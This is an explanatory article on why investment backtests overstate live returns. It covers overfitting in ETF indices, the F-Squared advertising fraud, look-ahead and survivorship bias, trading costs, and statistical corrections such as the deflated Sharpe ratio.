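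The measured decline seems more likely to overstate than understate the decline among all candidates, including the strategies that the ten institutions tested but never launched. The institutions probably rejected candidates with poor backtests, whose performance had less room to fall. Liu argues instead that the measured decline is a lower bound, because outsiders can't see the unlaunched strategies. For an investor, though, the launched strategies are the relevant ones.

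### Testing Liu's discount rule

Liu turns the findings into a rule for the expected return in the first live year:

expected live return = 0.137 × return in the year before launch − 5 × z

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the group's return in the year before launch exceeded its long-run average. Liu's example is a currency carry strategy that returned 12% in the year before launch, when z for carry was 1.5. The rule gives 1.6 − 7.5, or about −5.9% a year.

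Liu says the 5 is a rounded figure chosen to reproduce the four-point gap between the strongest and weakest fifths, but it is much too large for that. If z is roughly normal, it averages about 1.4 in the top fifth and −1.4 in the bottom fifth, so the averages are 2.8 standard deviations apart. A four-point gap is then about 1.4 points per standard deviation. The widest gap on Liu's chart, from +0.8 to −4.5, gives 1.9. With these values, the expected return in the example is between −0.5% and −1.2%.

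Even the smaller deduction probably counts the same loss twice. The gap between the fifths measures how far returns fell from the year before launch, and the first term of the rule already removes 86% of that year's return, including any part that came from the group's good run.

A rough check using Liu's own averages suggests that the rule predicts too low a return. Even if strategies in the top fifth had only the average return of 4.1% before launch, which is probably too low for strategies launched after strong runs, a fall of 4.5 points would leave them with about −0.4% afterwards. The rule predicts −6.4%. If that were right, investors could profit by betting against every strategy launched after a strong run. Liu sensibly advises giving little weight to a good final year before launch, particularly when similar strategies also did well, but the paper does not justify deducting a further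 5 points for each standard deviation.

### Indices built for exchange-traded funds

Backtests also help sell funds to the public. Most exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade on a stock exchange, follow an index. A company that creates an index can calculate what the index would have returned in earlier years and publish this back-filled history beside the later values.

Vanguard, a fund company that sells its own ETFs, examined 370 indices in 2012. ThinkAdvisor's *ETF Buyers Beware of Back-Filled Indexes* (2012) reports that the indices beat the broad American stock market by an average of 10.31% a year over five years of back-filled data, then trailed it by 0.93% a year in the five years after going live. According to Institutional Investor's *Study Finds Many ETF Indexes Misleading*, 87% of the indices beat the market in the back-filled period and 51% did afterwards.

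*The Smart Beta Mirage* (Huang, Song and Xiang, 2023) examined the causes more closely using "smart beta" ETFs, which weight stocks by a rule other than company size, such as favouring cheap or rising shares. The sample covers American share funds listed between 2000 and 2018, and LeCompte counts 238 of them in the 2020 draft. After an adjustment for how strongly each index moves with the market, the indices beat the market by 2.77% a year over an average of 13 years before the ETF's listing and trailed it by 0.44% a year over an average of six years afterwards. Both figures use index returns, so fund fees and trading costs did not cause the fall.

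They tested four explanations that would leave the backtests honest:

- Returns to the whole style, such as value, may have been declining, or sponsors may have listed funds after a good run for the style. When Huang and colleagues measured each index against the oldest one of the same style, which removes both effects, the fall was about as large.
- Money flowing into the funds may have pushed up the prices of the stocks they buy. Larger funds and funds with less liquid stocks did not suffer a larger fall.
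- Publication of the research behind the style may have attracted competitors. The fall was still significant when they used only the years after publication.

Overfitting explains the details better. Indices that combine several styles give a designer the most choices, and they had the best backtests and the largest declines. The decline for value and growth indices was 1.76% a year, the smallest of any type. The decline was larger where the ETF's sponsor had more influence over the design of the index. It was smaller for indices that several ETFs followed and for those derived from an established index such as the S&P 500, which limits the choice of stocks. No single pattern is decisive, but it is hard to think of another cause that would produce all of them.

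These results conflict with Liu's emphasis on the timing of launches. Liu's strategies span several asset classes, while Huang and colleagues' indices hold only American shares. But Huang and colleagues' study is the better evidence on why launched products disappoint, because it follows the products for an average of six years after listing, rather than the one year in Liu's main comparison, and tests timing against several other explanations.

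Designers have a commercial reason to overfit. In its first year, an ETF whose index had a backtested return one standard deviation higher attracted extra money equal to about 6% of its size each month, compared with a median monthly inflow of 11%. Huang and colleagues found that the newer indices charged significantly higher fees than the oldest index of the same style, and mostly gave investors less exposure to that style.

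### Advertising rules and the F-Squared case

As adopted in December 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Marketing Rule for investment advisers treats backtests, model portfolios and projected returns as hypothetical performance. An adviser may advertise backtests only if it has policies reasonably designed to ensure that they are relevant to the likely financial situation and investment objectives of the intended audience. It must also give that audience enough information to understand the criteria and assumptions behind the figures, and the risks and limitations of relying on them. These conditions are easier to meet for professional investors than for the general public. The rule does not specifically require an adviser to disclose how many variants of a strategy it tested.

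The best-known case of a misused backtest, F-Squared Investments' AlphaSector, predates this rule. AlphaSector was a strategy that moved money between ETFs for different industries. Fortune (2014) reports that in 2008 F-Squared had $189 in revenue and lost more than $600,000. That summer its chief executive, Howard Present, arranged to license a strategy that a wealth adviser's 20-year-old intern had developed. F-Squared eventually attracted more than $28 billion.

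From 2008 to 2013, the firm advertised a record for AlphaSector going back to April 2001. It said the results came from real client money and were "not backtested". According to the SEC (2014), the algorithm did not exist during the first seven years of that record, and the figures for those years came from a backtest.

The backtest was also wrong because an analyst had accidentally applied each trading signal to the week before the price change that produced it. The simulated portfolio therefore bought funds just before they rose and sold them just before they fell. This look-ahead inflated the results by about 350%. The SEC alleged that the analyst tried to explain the possible error to Present in September 2008, but the firm kept advertising the figures for another five years.

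F-Squared admitted wrongdoing in December 2014 and paid $35 million, and the SEC brought separate charges against Present. Other firms had passed the record on to their own clients. Virtus, which had hired F-Squared to help run its mutual funds, agreed to pay $16.5 million, according to the SEC's *Mutual Fund Adviser Advertised False Performance Claims* (2015). The SEC charged a third adviser, Cantella, in 2016. An investor who heard the same record from all three firms still had only one source for it, F-Squared. Account statements from clients who had followed the strategy since 2001 would have shown whether the record was real, but F-Squared could not have produced any.

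## Checking that the simulated trades could have been made

A programming error made the AlphaSector backtest apply each signal a week too early. Statistical corrections could not have removed this error, because they take the simulated returns as given and test only whether chance could explain them. An investor should therefore first check whether anyone could have made the trades at the prices and costs the backtest assumes.

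### Look-ahead and the planted leak

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) deliberately built a look-ahead fault into a backtest to see whether statistical tests would detect it. The data covered 453 large American stocks, and the program traded the 200 with the highest recent trading volume. One strategy received each stock's next-day return in advance. Gencay ran it alongside strategies without the fault, first on the design period and then on four held-out years.

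| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 (design) | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 (held out) | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given tomorrow's return | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 |
| Hold all stocks equally | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Random holdings | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| Momentum, long-short | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The leaking strategy got a perfect score on the deflated Sharpe ratio, which estimates how confident we can be that a result beats the best that luck alone would produce across all the trials. The score is correct as a measure of whether luck explains the returns, because anyone who knew tomorrow's prices would have earned them.

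The holdout failed because a leak, unlike a lucky fit, carries over from one period to the next. The same program runs on both periods, and the historical file contains the following day's price in both. Prices that do not exist yet are the only data that can't leak in this way, which is one reason for paper trading.

Gencay calls the planted leak an extreme counterexample and advises anyone who sees a two-digit Sharpe ratio to suspect the data. Smaller leaks are harder to notice because they can produce plausible Sharpe ratios. An alignment error that adds 0.02% a day adds about 5% a year, which at an annual volatility of 10% would raise a Sharpe ratio from 0.3 to 0.8.

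Two reruns of the backtest can reveal such errors. The first delays every trade by one more day. A slow strategy such as the 200-day rule should lose little, so if most of the profit disappears, either the program uses information too early or the strategy depends on very fast trading. The second rerun leaves out all data after some past date. If its positions on that date differ from those in the full backtest, later data influenced the earlier decision.

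Gencay's system limits strategies to inputs from an approved list that excludes future information, and it starts every position the day after its signal. This protects against leaks through the strategies' rules, but not against later information already in the data file.

### Revised data and missing companies

Economic statistics are a common source of this second kind of leak. Suppose a rule sells shares when the economy shrinks. The statistics office first reports growth of 0.3% for a quarter, then a year later revises the figure to −0.2%. If the data file stores only the latest figure, the simulated investor sells on information that nobody had at the time.

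Share prices can cause the same problem. Data suppliers adjust old prices for share splits, so a share that traded at $40 and later split ten for one appears in the file at $4. A rule that buys shares below $5 will then pick it, although its price at the time was $40. Companies tend to split their shares after large rises, so the rule tends to pick shares that later rose. Strategies that use only percentage changes in price do not have this problem.

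To check whether revised data improved a backtest's results, a researcher can rerun it with the figures as first published and see whether the results get worse. A program may also fill a gap in the data with a number that became known only later. In a test of cryptocurrency futures, Deng (2025), in *AutoQuant*, avoids this by filling gaps with the last known value, never with later data.

Data files that leave out failed companies produce survivorship bias. Suppose 95 of 100 companies return 10% in one year and the other five go bankrupt, leaving their shareholders with nothing. An investor who put equal amounts into all 100 earned 4.5%, but a file of only the surviving companies shows 10%.

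Requiring complete price histories creates survivorship bias, because it excludes companies that failed during the period. In *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) used 180 S&P 500 stocks with complete prices from 2018 to 2024. They wrote that the complete histories removed concerns about survivorship bias, but the requirement ruled out stocks such as SVB Financial, which was in the index until its bank failed in March 2023. The bias matters little in their study, which compares backtesting programs with each other, but it would distort a test of whether a strategy makes money.

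Gencay also started from a current list of companies, and only eight of the 453 stocks left the market during the sample. Gencay argues that this makes active strategies look better than they were, which would make their failure in the study more convincing. That is right for strategies that buy shares, but those that sell short also miss the profits they would have made on companies that collapsed. Momentum sells recent losers short, so it may look worse in such data than it was.

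The clearest sign of survivorship bias is a dataset that covers many years but includes almost no companies that failed or were taken over. An investor can also check whether holding every stock in the dataset would have beaten a published index with the same weighting.

### Prices that nobody could have traded at

A backtest that uses only information available at the time can still assume impossible trades. Suppose a strategy places an order to buy a share at $50 or less, and the lowest price that day is exactly $50. The backtest records a purchase, but the real order may not have been filled, because other buyers may have been ahead in the queue and few shares may have traded at that price. If the price instead fell through $50 to $45, the real order would certainly be filled. The real investor therefore makes all the purchases that immediately lose money but misses some of the good ones.

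A backtest that uses only prices can also include orders too large to fill, such as buying $2 million of a share on a day when investors traded only $500,000 of it. Comparing each simulated order with that day's trading volume identifies these orders. If the simulated prices are doubtful, the investor can rerun the backtest at the next day's average price. If the profit disappears, it depended on getting particular prices at particular moments.

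### Spread, market impact and borrowing

Even an ordinary order costs more than the commission, because the investor also pays the spread between buying and selling prices. If an investor can buy a share at $50.05 and sell it at $49.95, a backtest that uses a price of $50 leaves out a cost of 0.1% on every trade.

Market impact is the price change that an investor's own order causes. Practitioners usually assume it grows with the square root of the order size. If an order for 1% of a day's volume moves the price by 0.1%, one for 4% of the volume moves it by about 0.2%. The total cost of market impact is then eight times as high for the larger order, because it involves four times as many shares and the cost per share is twice as high. A backtest that shows the same percentage return for a $1 million fund and a $1 billion fund has left out market impact.

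Short sellers also pay a fee to borrow shares. *Accounting for the Anomaly Zoo* (2019), citing two earlier studies, puts the average cost of short selling at 0.10% to 0.20% a month. Some shares cannot be borrowed at all. A strategy that earns most of its profit from short positions is a warning sign, especially if the shares are in small or distressed companies.

A backtest described as "after costs" may include only some trading costs. Deng tested one Bitcoin strategy under three cost assumptions, using futures contracts whose holders regularly pay each other a funding charge. The Sharpe ratio was 2.71 with no costs, 2.51 after exchange fees, and 2.05 after also deducting the funding charge and an allowance for worse prices than the backtest assumed. Exchange fees accounted for less than a third of the total fall. None of the three tests included market impact.

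In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) checked 75 trading tests from papers on language models in finance. The researchers deducted no trading costs in 51% of the tests, charged a flat rate in 40%, and estimated costs from data in only 9%. The papers came from one curated collection and Zhang sells research tools in this field, but he has released his coding of the tests so that others can check it.

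### A worked example

A hypothetical long-short strategy with $1 million of capital buys $1 million of shares and sells another $1 million short. Before costs, it returns 6% a year above the risk-free rate with a volatility of 10%, so its Sharpe ratio is 0.6. Each month it replaces a quarter of the shares on each side.

1. Replacing a holding takes two trades, one to close the old position and one to open the new one. The strategy therefore trades $500,000 a month on each side, or $1 million in total, which comes to 12 times its capital in a year.
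2. Yin and colleagues use a cost of 0.18% per trade, based on what a retail broker charges for large American shares plus a small allowance for market impact. At that rate, trading costs 12 × 0.18%, or 2.16% a year.
3. Borrowing the shares at 0.15% a month, the middle of the range above, costs another 1.8% a year.
4. The return after costs is 6 − 2.16 − 1.8, or about 2.0%. Costs hardly change the volatility, so the Sharpe ratio falls to 0.20.

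Deducting costs lengthens the live record the strategy needs for an expected t-statistic of 2 from about eleven years to almost a century.

The result depends heavily on turnover and on the assumed rates. Gencay assumes much lower rates of 0.03% per trade for commission and spread and 0.5% a year for borrowing, and then adds market impact. The table shows the same strategy under both sets of rates, leaving out Gencay's market impact because it depends on the fund's size.

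| Share of each side replaced per month | Yearly trading as a multiple of capital | Sharpe ratio at 0.18% per trade and 1.8% for borrowing | Sharpe ratio at 0.03% per trade and 0.5% for borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 25% | 12 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 24 | −0.01 | 0.48 |

If the strategy replaces half its holdings each month, it is worthless at the first set of rates and still attractive at the second.

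### How much trading costs in practice

Researchers who measured real costs also disagree. Patton and Weller (2018), in *What You See is Not What You Get*, compared the returns that factors such as momentum and value earned on paper with what 4,267 American mutual funds earned from the same exposures between 1970 and 2016. They used fund returns before fees, so the gap reflects the difficulty of carrying out the strategies. For momentum the gap was 7.2% to 7.6% a year, most of the paper profit. For value it was 2.6% to 4.1%, and for company size and the market it was about zero. Patton and Weller consider these figures lower bounds for a typical fund, because funds that trade a factor cheaply probably choose more exposure to it.

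Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz (2018), in *Trading Costs*, came to a much more favourable conclusion. They studied $1.7 trillion of actual trades by one large money manager in 21 developed markets over 19 years, and found costs about a tenth as large as earlier studies had suggested. According to Patton and Weller, an earlier version of the paper concluded that value, size and momentum strategies could each absorb tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. All three authors have worked with AQR, an investment firm that uses many of these strategies.

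Frazzini and colleagues acknowledge that one investor's costs may not apply to others, as quoted in Alpha Architect's *The Best Research Paper Ever Written on Trading Costs*. But they point out that their model accurately predicted the costs of a Vanguard and a BlackRock index fund, according to Institutional Investor's *AQR Investor Worries Over Trading Costs May Be Overblown*. This supports their estimates of the cost per trade for large, patient traders. It is weaker evidence about the cost of momentum strategies, because index funds trade far less and don't need to sell short.

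Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies measured different things. Frazzini and colleagues measured the cost of trades carried out by AQR, a skilled manager, while Patton and Weller measured everything that kept ordinary funds from earning the paper return. Patton and Weller attribute about half of the momentum gap to the funds' inability to sell short, and about one percentage point a year to the difficulty of investing in the smallest companies. A fund that can sell short cheaply should therefore expect a smaller gap. But unless a fund's trading records show that its costs are low, an investor has little reason to assume it trades as cheaply as AQR.

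Turnover is a useful first filter. Alpha Architect quotes a study which found that most stock anomalies with turnover below 50% a month still earned significant returns after costs when designed to limit trading, but few with higher turnover did. The most effective technique was to set a stricter standard for buying a share than for keeping it, for example by buying shares ranked in the top tenth and selling them only when they drop out of the top fifth.

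Low trading costs can't make a strategy worthwhile once its return before costs has faded. Chen and Velikov's *Zeroing in on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* estimates the expected return of 204 published anomalies after publication, with modern trading and after paying the spread. The average is 0.04% a month, and combining the anomalies raises the return to about 0.20%. Borrowing fees of 0.10% to 0.20% a month would take between half and all of the higher return, before any market impact.

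### Different programs, different results

The program that runs the backtest can also apply the stated costs wrongly. Yin and colleagues ran 15 strategies through five backtesting programs, using the same prices from 2020 to 2024 and the same stated costs. For the one strategy with no trading costs, all five programs gave identical results. For 12 of the 15 strategies, total returns over the five years differed by less than 0.5% between any two programs. The difference grew with the amount of trading and reached 3.71% for a strategy that replaced its whole portfolio every month at double the normal cost. Each strategy's Sharpe ratio had the same sign in all five programs.

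The 3.71% is a relative difference in five-year total returns, so Yin and colleagues are wrong to equate it with about $37 million a year for a $1 billion portfolio. The largest spread they report is 2.3 percentage points of total return, or about $23 million over the five years. That is small compared with the effect of choosing a different cost assumption.

The errors they found and fixed before the comparison were far more serious. Backtrader, a widely used free program, divides the commission rate by 100 unless the user changes a setting. A user who enters 0.0018, meaning 0.18%, pays only 0.0018% per trade. In the worked example, this would cut the yearly trading cost from 2.16% to 0.02% and raise the Sharpe ratio from 0.20 to 0.42, and the chart of returns would show nothing odd.

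Backtrader also rejected purchases for lack of cash when the sales meant to pay for them came later in the queue. Before the fixes, its result for the zero-cost strategy differed from the others by 97%. The commission error cannot have contributed, so the rejected orders probably explain the whole difference. Another program, NautilusTrader, stopped without reporting an error after 62 of the 1,258 trading days, and Yin and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

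Running the backtest in a second program is an easy way to catch coding and cost errors. It cannot catch faults in the inputs, because a signal that contains future information or a data file that omits failed companies will produce the same inflated result in every program.

### What to ask the strategy's author for

Published papers often lack the information needed for these checks. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies and found none that fully addressed the timing of information, the choice of stocks or trading costs. An investor considering a strategy can ask its author directly for:

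- a log of every simulated order, with its time, size and price, and the time at which the information behind it became public
- the list of stocks the strategy could choose from on each date, including those that later failed, and the source of any revised data
- the results with every trade delayed by one day, and with the data cut off at several past dates
- the yearly turnover, with separate figures for commission, spread, market impact and borrowing at the amount of money the investor plans to commit
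- the break-even cost per trade, which Zhang also recommends that researchers report; in the worked example it is (6 − 1.8) ÷ 12, or 0.35%
- the results from a second backtesting program, with the total costs charged in each.

An author who wants to keep a strategy's rules secret can still provide the order log. The investor can then compare the simulated trades with independent price and volume data, and recalculate the returns using their own broker's rates.

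## Correcting a Sharpe ratio for the number of strategies tried

A backtest that passes every check on its trades and costs can still have a high Sharpe ratio by luck if its author picked it from many trials. An investor who knows the number of trials can estimate how high a ratio luck alone would have produced. The calculation assumes that every strategy tried has a true Sharpe ratio of zero.

### How good the best worthless strategy looks

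Over a record of y years, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. For five years this is 0.447, so one worthless strategy will usually show a ratio between −0.9 and 0.9. The best of many will usually look better than that. Bailey and colleagues give a formula for its average score:

expected best ratio ≈ S × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

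- N is the number of trials, which the formula assumes to be independent of each other.
- S is the spread of the trials' scores, meaning the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios.
- Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a draw from the standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1) stays below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.
- e is 2.718, the base of natural logarithms, and γ (gamma) is 0.577, the Euler–Mascheroni constant.

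With 100 trials over five years, the formula works as follows.

1. One draw in 100 from the bell curve exceeds 2.33. The highest of 100 draws stays below 2.33 in about 37% of searches.
2. One draw in 272, which is 100 × e, exceeds 2.68. The highest of 100 draws stays below 2.68 in about 69% of searches.
3. The average of the highest draw lies between these two values. When N is large, the highest draw follows a known distribution whose average is a fraction γ of the way from the lower value to the higher one. This gives 2.33 + 0.577 × (2.68 − 2.33), or 2.53.
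4. Multiplying by the spread of 0.447 gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1.13.

A researcher who tries 100 worthless strategies on five years of data should therefore expect the best one to show a Sharpe ratio above 1. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of trials.

| Independent worthless trials | Expected best, in standard deviations | Expected best Sharpe ratio over 5 years | Years of data at which the expected best is 1.0 |
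|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 14.9 |

The expected best Sharpe ratio rises fastest over the first few trials. Going from one trial to ten raises it by 0.70, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by 0.27. Even a simple strategy can allow many trials. Bailey and colleagues point out that seven yes-or-no settings make 128 variants, and the best of 128 worthless variants has an expected Sharpe ratio above 2.6 on one year of data.

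### The minimum backtest length

The last column of the table shows what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length, which equals (expected best in standard deviations ÷ Sharpe ratio of interest)². It is always less than 2 × ln(N) ÷ (Sharpe ratio of interest)², where N is the number of trials. This upper bound is easier to calculate but considerably overstates the length for small searches. For 45 trials and a Sharpe ratio of 1.0, it gives 7.6 years instead of 5.

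In their two best-known examples, a researcher should try no more than 45 independent variants on five years of data, and no more than seven on two years. They write that a researcher who goes beyond 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1.0. That claim is too strong, because the formula gives an average. The best of 45 worthless strategies reaches 1.0 over five years in about 44% of searches.

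By the same arithmetic, the minimum length offers little protection, because it leaves a 44% chance of being fooled, which an investor would hardly accept. Bailey and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. The minimum also grows quickly as the Sharpe ratio falls. At a ratio of 0.5, typical of many real strategies, 45 trials need 20 years of data.

The minimum track record length is how long a record one strategy needs to show that its Sharpe ratio is above zero. A strategy with a measured ratio of 1.5 needs only a little over a year of data to show this at 95% confidence. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) warns against confusing this measure with the similarly named minimum backtest length, because the minimum track record length ignores the number of trials.

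### The probabilistic and deflated Sharpe ratios

A required length gives only a yes or no. The probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR), which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, gives the confidence that a strategy's true ratio is above some benchmark B:

PSR = Φ( (SR − B) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²) )

Here SR is the measured Sharpe ratio, T is the number of returns, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Skewness is negative when extreme losses are larger than extreme gains. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme returns are more common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis widen the margin of error, which lowers confidence in a good result.

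The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is the probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR) with its benchmark, B, set to the highest Sharpe ratio expected among N strategies whose true Sharpe ratio is zero. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) presented it as a correction for both picking the best of many trials and non-normal returns.

Suppose a strategy shows a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 1,250 daily returns, or five years of 250 trading days each. It is the best of 100 trials whose ratios have a standard deviation of 0.447. Its daily returns have a skewness of −0.5 and a kurtosis of 6.

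1. The formula needs daily figures, so divide the yearly ratio by √250. This gives 0.0949.
2. The bottom part of the formula is √(1 + 0.5 × 0.0949 + 1.25 × 0.0949²), or 1.029.
3. Against a benchmark of zero, the result is 0.0949 × √1,249 ÷ 1.029 = 3.26 standard deviations. The confidence is above 0.999.
4. The expected best of 100 worthless trials is 1.13 a year, or 0.0715 a day. Against this benchmark the result is (0.0949 − 0.0715) × √1,249 ÷ 1.029 = 0.80 standard deviations, and the confidence falls to 0.79.

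Researchers usually ask for a DSR of at least 0.95. To reach it here, the strategy would need a measured ratio of about 1.9.

An easy mistake is to put the yearly ratios into the formula with the number of daily returns. In this example, doing so raises the DSR from 0.79 to more than 0.999999. López de Prado and Lewis (2018) stress in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods* that the ratio must have the same frequency as the returns.

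Skewness and kurtosis hardly matter in the example, since bell-curve returns would also have given a DSR of 0.79. The trial count and the spread matter far more:

| Number of trials | DSR with a spread of 0.30 | DSR with a spread of 0.447 | DSR with a spread of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

A seller who reports a DSR without these two inputs has therefore told an investor very little.

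### A pairs trade chosen from 901 policies

*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (Graziano, 2026) applies the deflated Sharpe ratio to a strategy that trades PepsiCo against Coca-Cola. When the gap between the two share prices becomes unusually wide, the strategy bets that it will narrow. Graziano used data from 2013 to 2018 to estimate the normal gap, then tried 901 combinations of entry and exit levels on data from 2018 to 2023.

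The winning combination made nine round-trip trades, earned $16,941 on $100,000 after costs, and had a Sharpe ratio of 0.67. Much of the profit came from the market turmoil of February to April 2020. Without those months, the ratio fell to 0.28 and the profit to $5,759. Graziano calculated a DSR of 0.423 for this reduced sample, which means that the 0.28 ratio was slightly below the expected ratio for the best of 901 worthless policies.

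This DSR implies a benchmark of about 0.37. If the 901 policies had been independent, the benchmark would have been about 1.5 and the DSR below 0.01. The policies differ in only two settings and often hold the same positions, so the spread of their scores is about 0.11 instead of 0.46.

The correction was hardly necessary in this case, because a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 over less than five years gives only about 0.73 confidence that the true ratio is above zero, even before accounting for the number of strategies tried.

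From 2023 the strategy made a single trade and lost $28,131. One trade is too little evidence to confirm that the backtest was overfit, and Graziano found signs that the relationship between the two share prices had broken down. The estimated number of Coca-Cola shares needed to balance each PepsiCo share had changed sign. A DSR measures only selection luck, so it cannot be used to predict a change like this.

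### Harvey and Liu's discount

Some investors want a corrected Sharpe ratio rather than a confidence level. Harvey and Liu calculate one from the p-value, the probability that a worthless strategy would show a result at least as far from zero as the one observed. Their main example is a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years, and it assumes 200 independent tests.

1. The ratio corresponds to a t-statistic of about 3.35 and a p-value of 0.0008.
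2. The chance that at least one of 200 worthless strategies does this well is 1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰, or about 0.15.
3. A single strategy with a p-value of 0.15 would have a Sharpe ratio of 0.32 over 20 years. The discount is therefore about 60%.

For the strategy with a ratio of 1.5 over five years and 100 trials, the same steps give about 0.8, a discount of 47%.

The discount is generally larger for strategies with lower Sharpe ratios. Correcting for 50 tests, Harvey and Liu halve the ratio of a strategy that buys shares with high earnings relative to their price, from 0.43 to 0.21. They cut the ratio of a strategy that favours low-risk shares by only 8%, from 0.78 to 0.72. In their charts, ratios below 0.4 usually fall by more than half, and ratios above 1.0 fall by at most a quarter.

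Those two ranges are unreliable for shorter records, because the discount depends on the t-statistic, which depends on both the Sharpe ratio and the length of the record. The Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years is well above 1.0 but still loses almost half its value.

Harvey and Liu also offer three ways to adjust a whole list of p-values. In their example, five of six strategies pass the usual 5% test when judged one at a time. The Bonferroni method multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, and only one strategy still passes. Holm's method multiplies the larger p-values by less, and two pass. With the method of Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli (BHY), four pass. Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of accepting even one worthless strategy, while BHY limits the expected share of worthless strategies among those accepted.

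Harvey and Liu recommend BHY for finance and compare the stricter methods to the standards for a space mission, where one failed part is a catastrophe. López de Prado and Lewis disagree, because a seller usually shows an investor only the best of the strategies that passed. If that one is worthless, it doesn't help the investor that most of the others were good. A firm that will trade thirty of its own strategies together can accept a few bad ones and use BHY, but an investor who is offered a single product should use the stricter standard.

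The method can also give the minimum return a strategy needs. With 10% volatility and 20 years of data, a strategy needs an average return of 4.4% a year if only one test was run. With 300 tests, it needs 7.4% under BHY and 8.4% under Bonferroni.

The discounted ratio is the Sharpe ratio that would have been equally convincing if the researcher had tried only one strategy. It is easy to misread as a forecast, but it does not estimate the strategy's true ratio or account for costs or later competition.

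### Testing all the trials together

A researcher who has kept the returns of every trial can avoid counting independent trials altogether. The economist Halbert White published a method for this in 2000, called the Reality Check. It measures how well the best of these particular trials would do by luck:

1. Subtract each trial's average return from its returns, so that none of the trials has an edge.
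2. Create an artificial history by drawing short runs of dates at random from the real one, using the same dates for every trial.
3. Record the best average return among the trials in that artificial history.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose best result beats the real winner.

Using the same dates for every trial preserves the similarities between them. A thousand nearly identical strategies rise and fall together in the artificial histories, so they raise the best score barely more than one of them would.

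The Reality Check is less likely to detect a real winner when the search included many terrible strategies. Step 1 raises their average return to zero, so they can produce lucky winners in the artificial histories even though they had no real chance of winning. Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability reduces this problem by adjusting the starting averages, which Yin and colleagues say improves the test's power to detect real skill. A third method, by Romano and Wolf, identifies all the strategies that beat the benchmark instead of testing only whether the best one does.

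These tests suit a firm examining its own research. All three require the returns of the rejected trials, which an outside investor rarely gets. Anyone who has those returns can also calculate the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO).

### A discount for a strategy that someone kept improving

The methods so far assume that researchers search through a list of strategies. Often, researchers instead start with one reasonable idea, find its backtest disappointing, and adjust the idea until the backtest looks good enough. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud, of the investment firm Capital Fund Management, model this process in *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019).

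In the model, the original idea has a true Sharpe ratio above zero, and the firm's investment committee accepts only backtests above some threshold. If the first backtest clears the threshold, the researcher presents it unchanged. Otherwise the researcher adjusts the strategy, for example by changing a parameter or dropping some markets, until the backtest passes. The model represents each adjustment by reversing the strategy's bets in a small, randomly chosen part of the history, and assumes that no adjustment improves future results. Reversing 5% of the bets leaves the new strategy about 90% correlated with the original and lowers its true ratio by 10%.

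Rej and colleagues find that the backtested Sharpe ratio is about twice the out-of-sample one, given a threshold of 0.7, adjustments of about that size, and true ratios of 0.3 to 0.5. They note that this matches their own experience and the customary 50% discount.

The result depends heavily on the true ratio, which the investor wants to know. In a long backtest, nearly every idea with a true ratio below the threshold needs adjustment, and the adjusted versions end up with backtested ratios just above it. The discount factor is then close to the threshold divided by the lowered true ratio, which is 0.7 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5), or 1.6, for a true ratio of 0.5, and 2.6 for a true ratio of 0.3. Agreement with the customary discount is therefore weak evidence for the model.

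The model also cannot show that a strategy is worthless, because it assumes the idea is valid. It is still useful when nobody has counted the adjustments. It shows that raising a committee's threshold will mostly produce backtests with more overfitting, and that a ratio just above a known threshold is suspect. More data do not solve the problem, since a longer history also gives the researcher more periods to fit.

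### Trials that nobody reported

Corrections based on a trial count fail if the count is wrong. Bailey and colleagues say that researchers almost never report the count, and compare the omission to an old fraud in which a manager emails stock market forecasts to 10,240 people, telling half that the market will rise next month and half that it will fall. Each month the manager drops the people who received the wrong forecast and repeats the split with the rest. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and know nothing about the 10,230 who were dropped.

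Software can count the strategies tried. In Gencay's system, a single program evaluates every candidate strategy and records it whether or not the result is good. The record is complete for that system, but it cannot include ideas that the researcher tried elsewhere or took from earlier papers. Harvey and Liu count at least 316 factors that academics had tested on American shares, and anyone who starts from the successful ones is relying partly on tests that the record omits.

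The trial count also has to include trials added as research continues. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) corrected for 545 trials when judging the strategies it had specified in advance. Further exploratory work brought the total to 1,620, and the paper corrected for all 1,620 when judging the strategies from that work.

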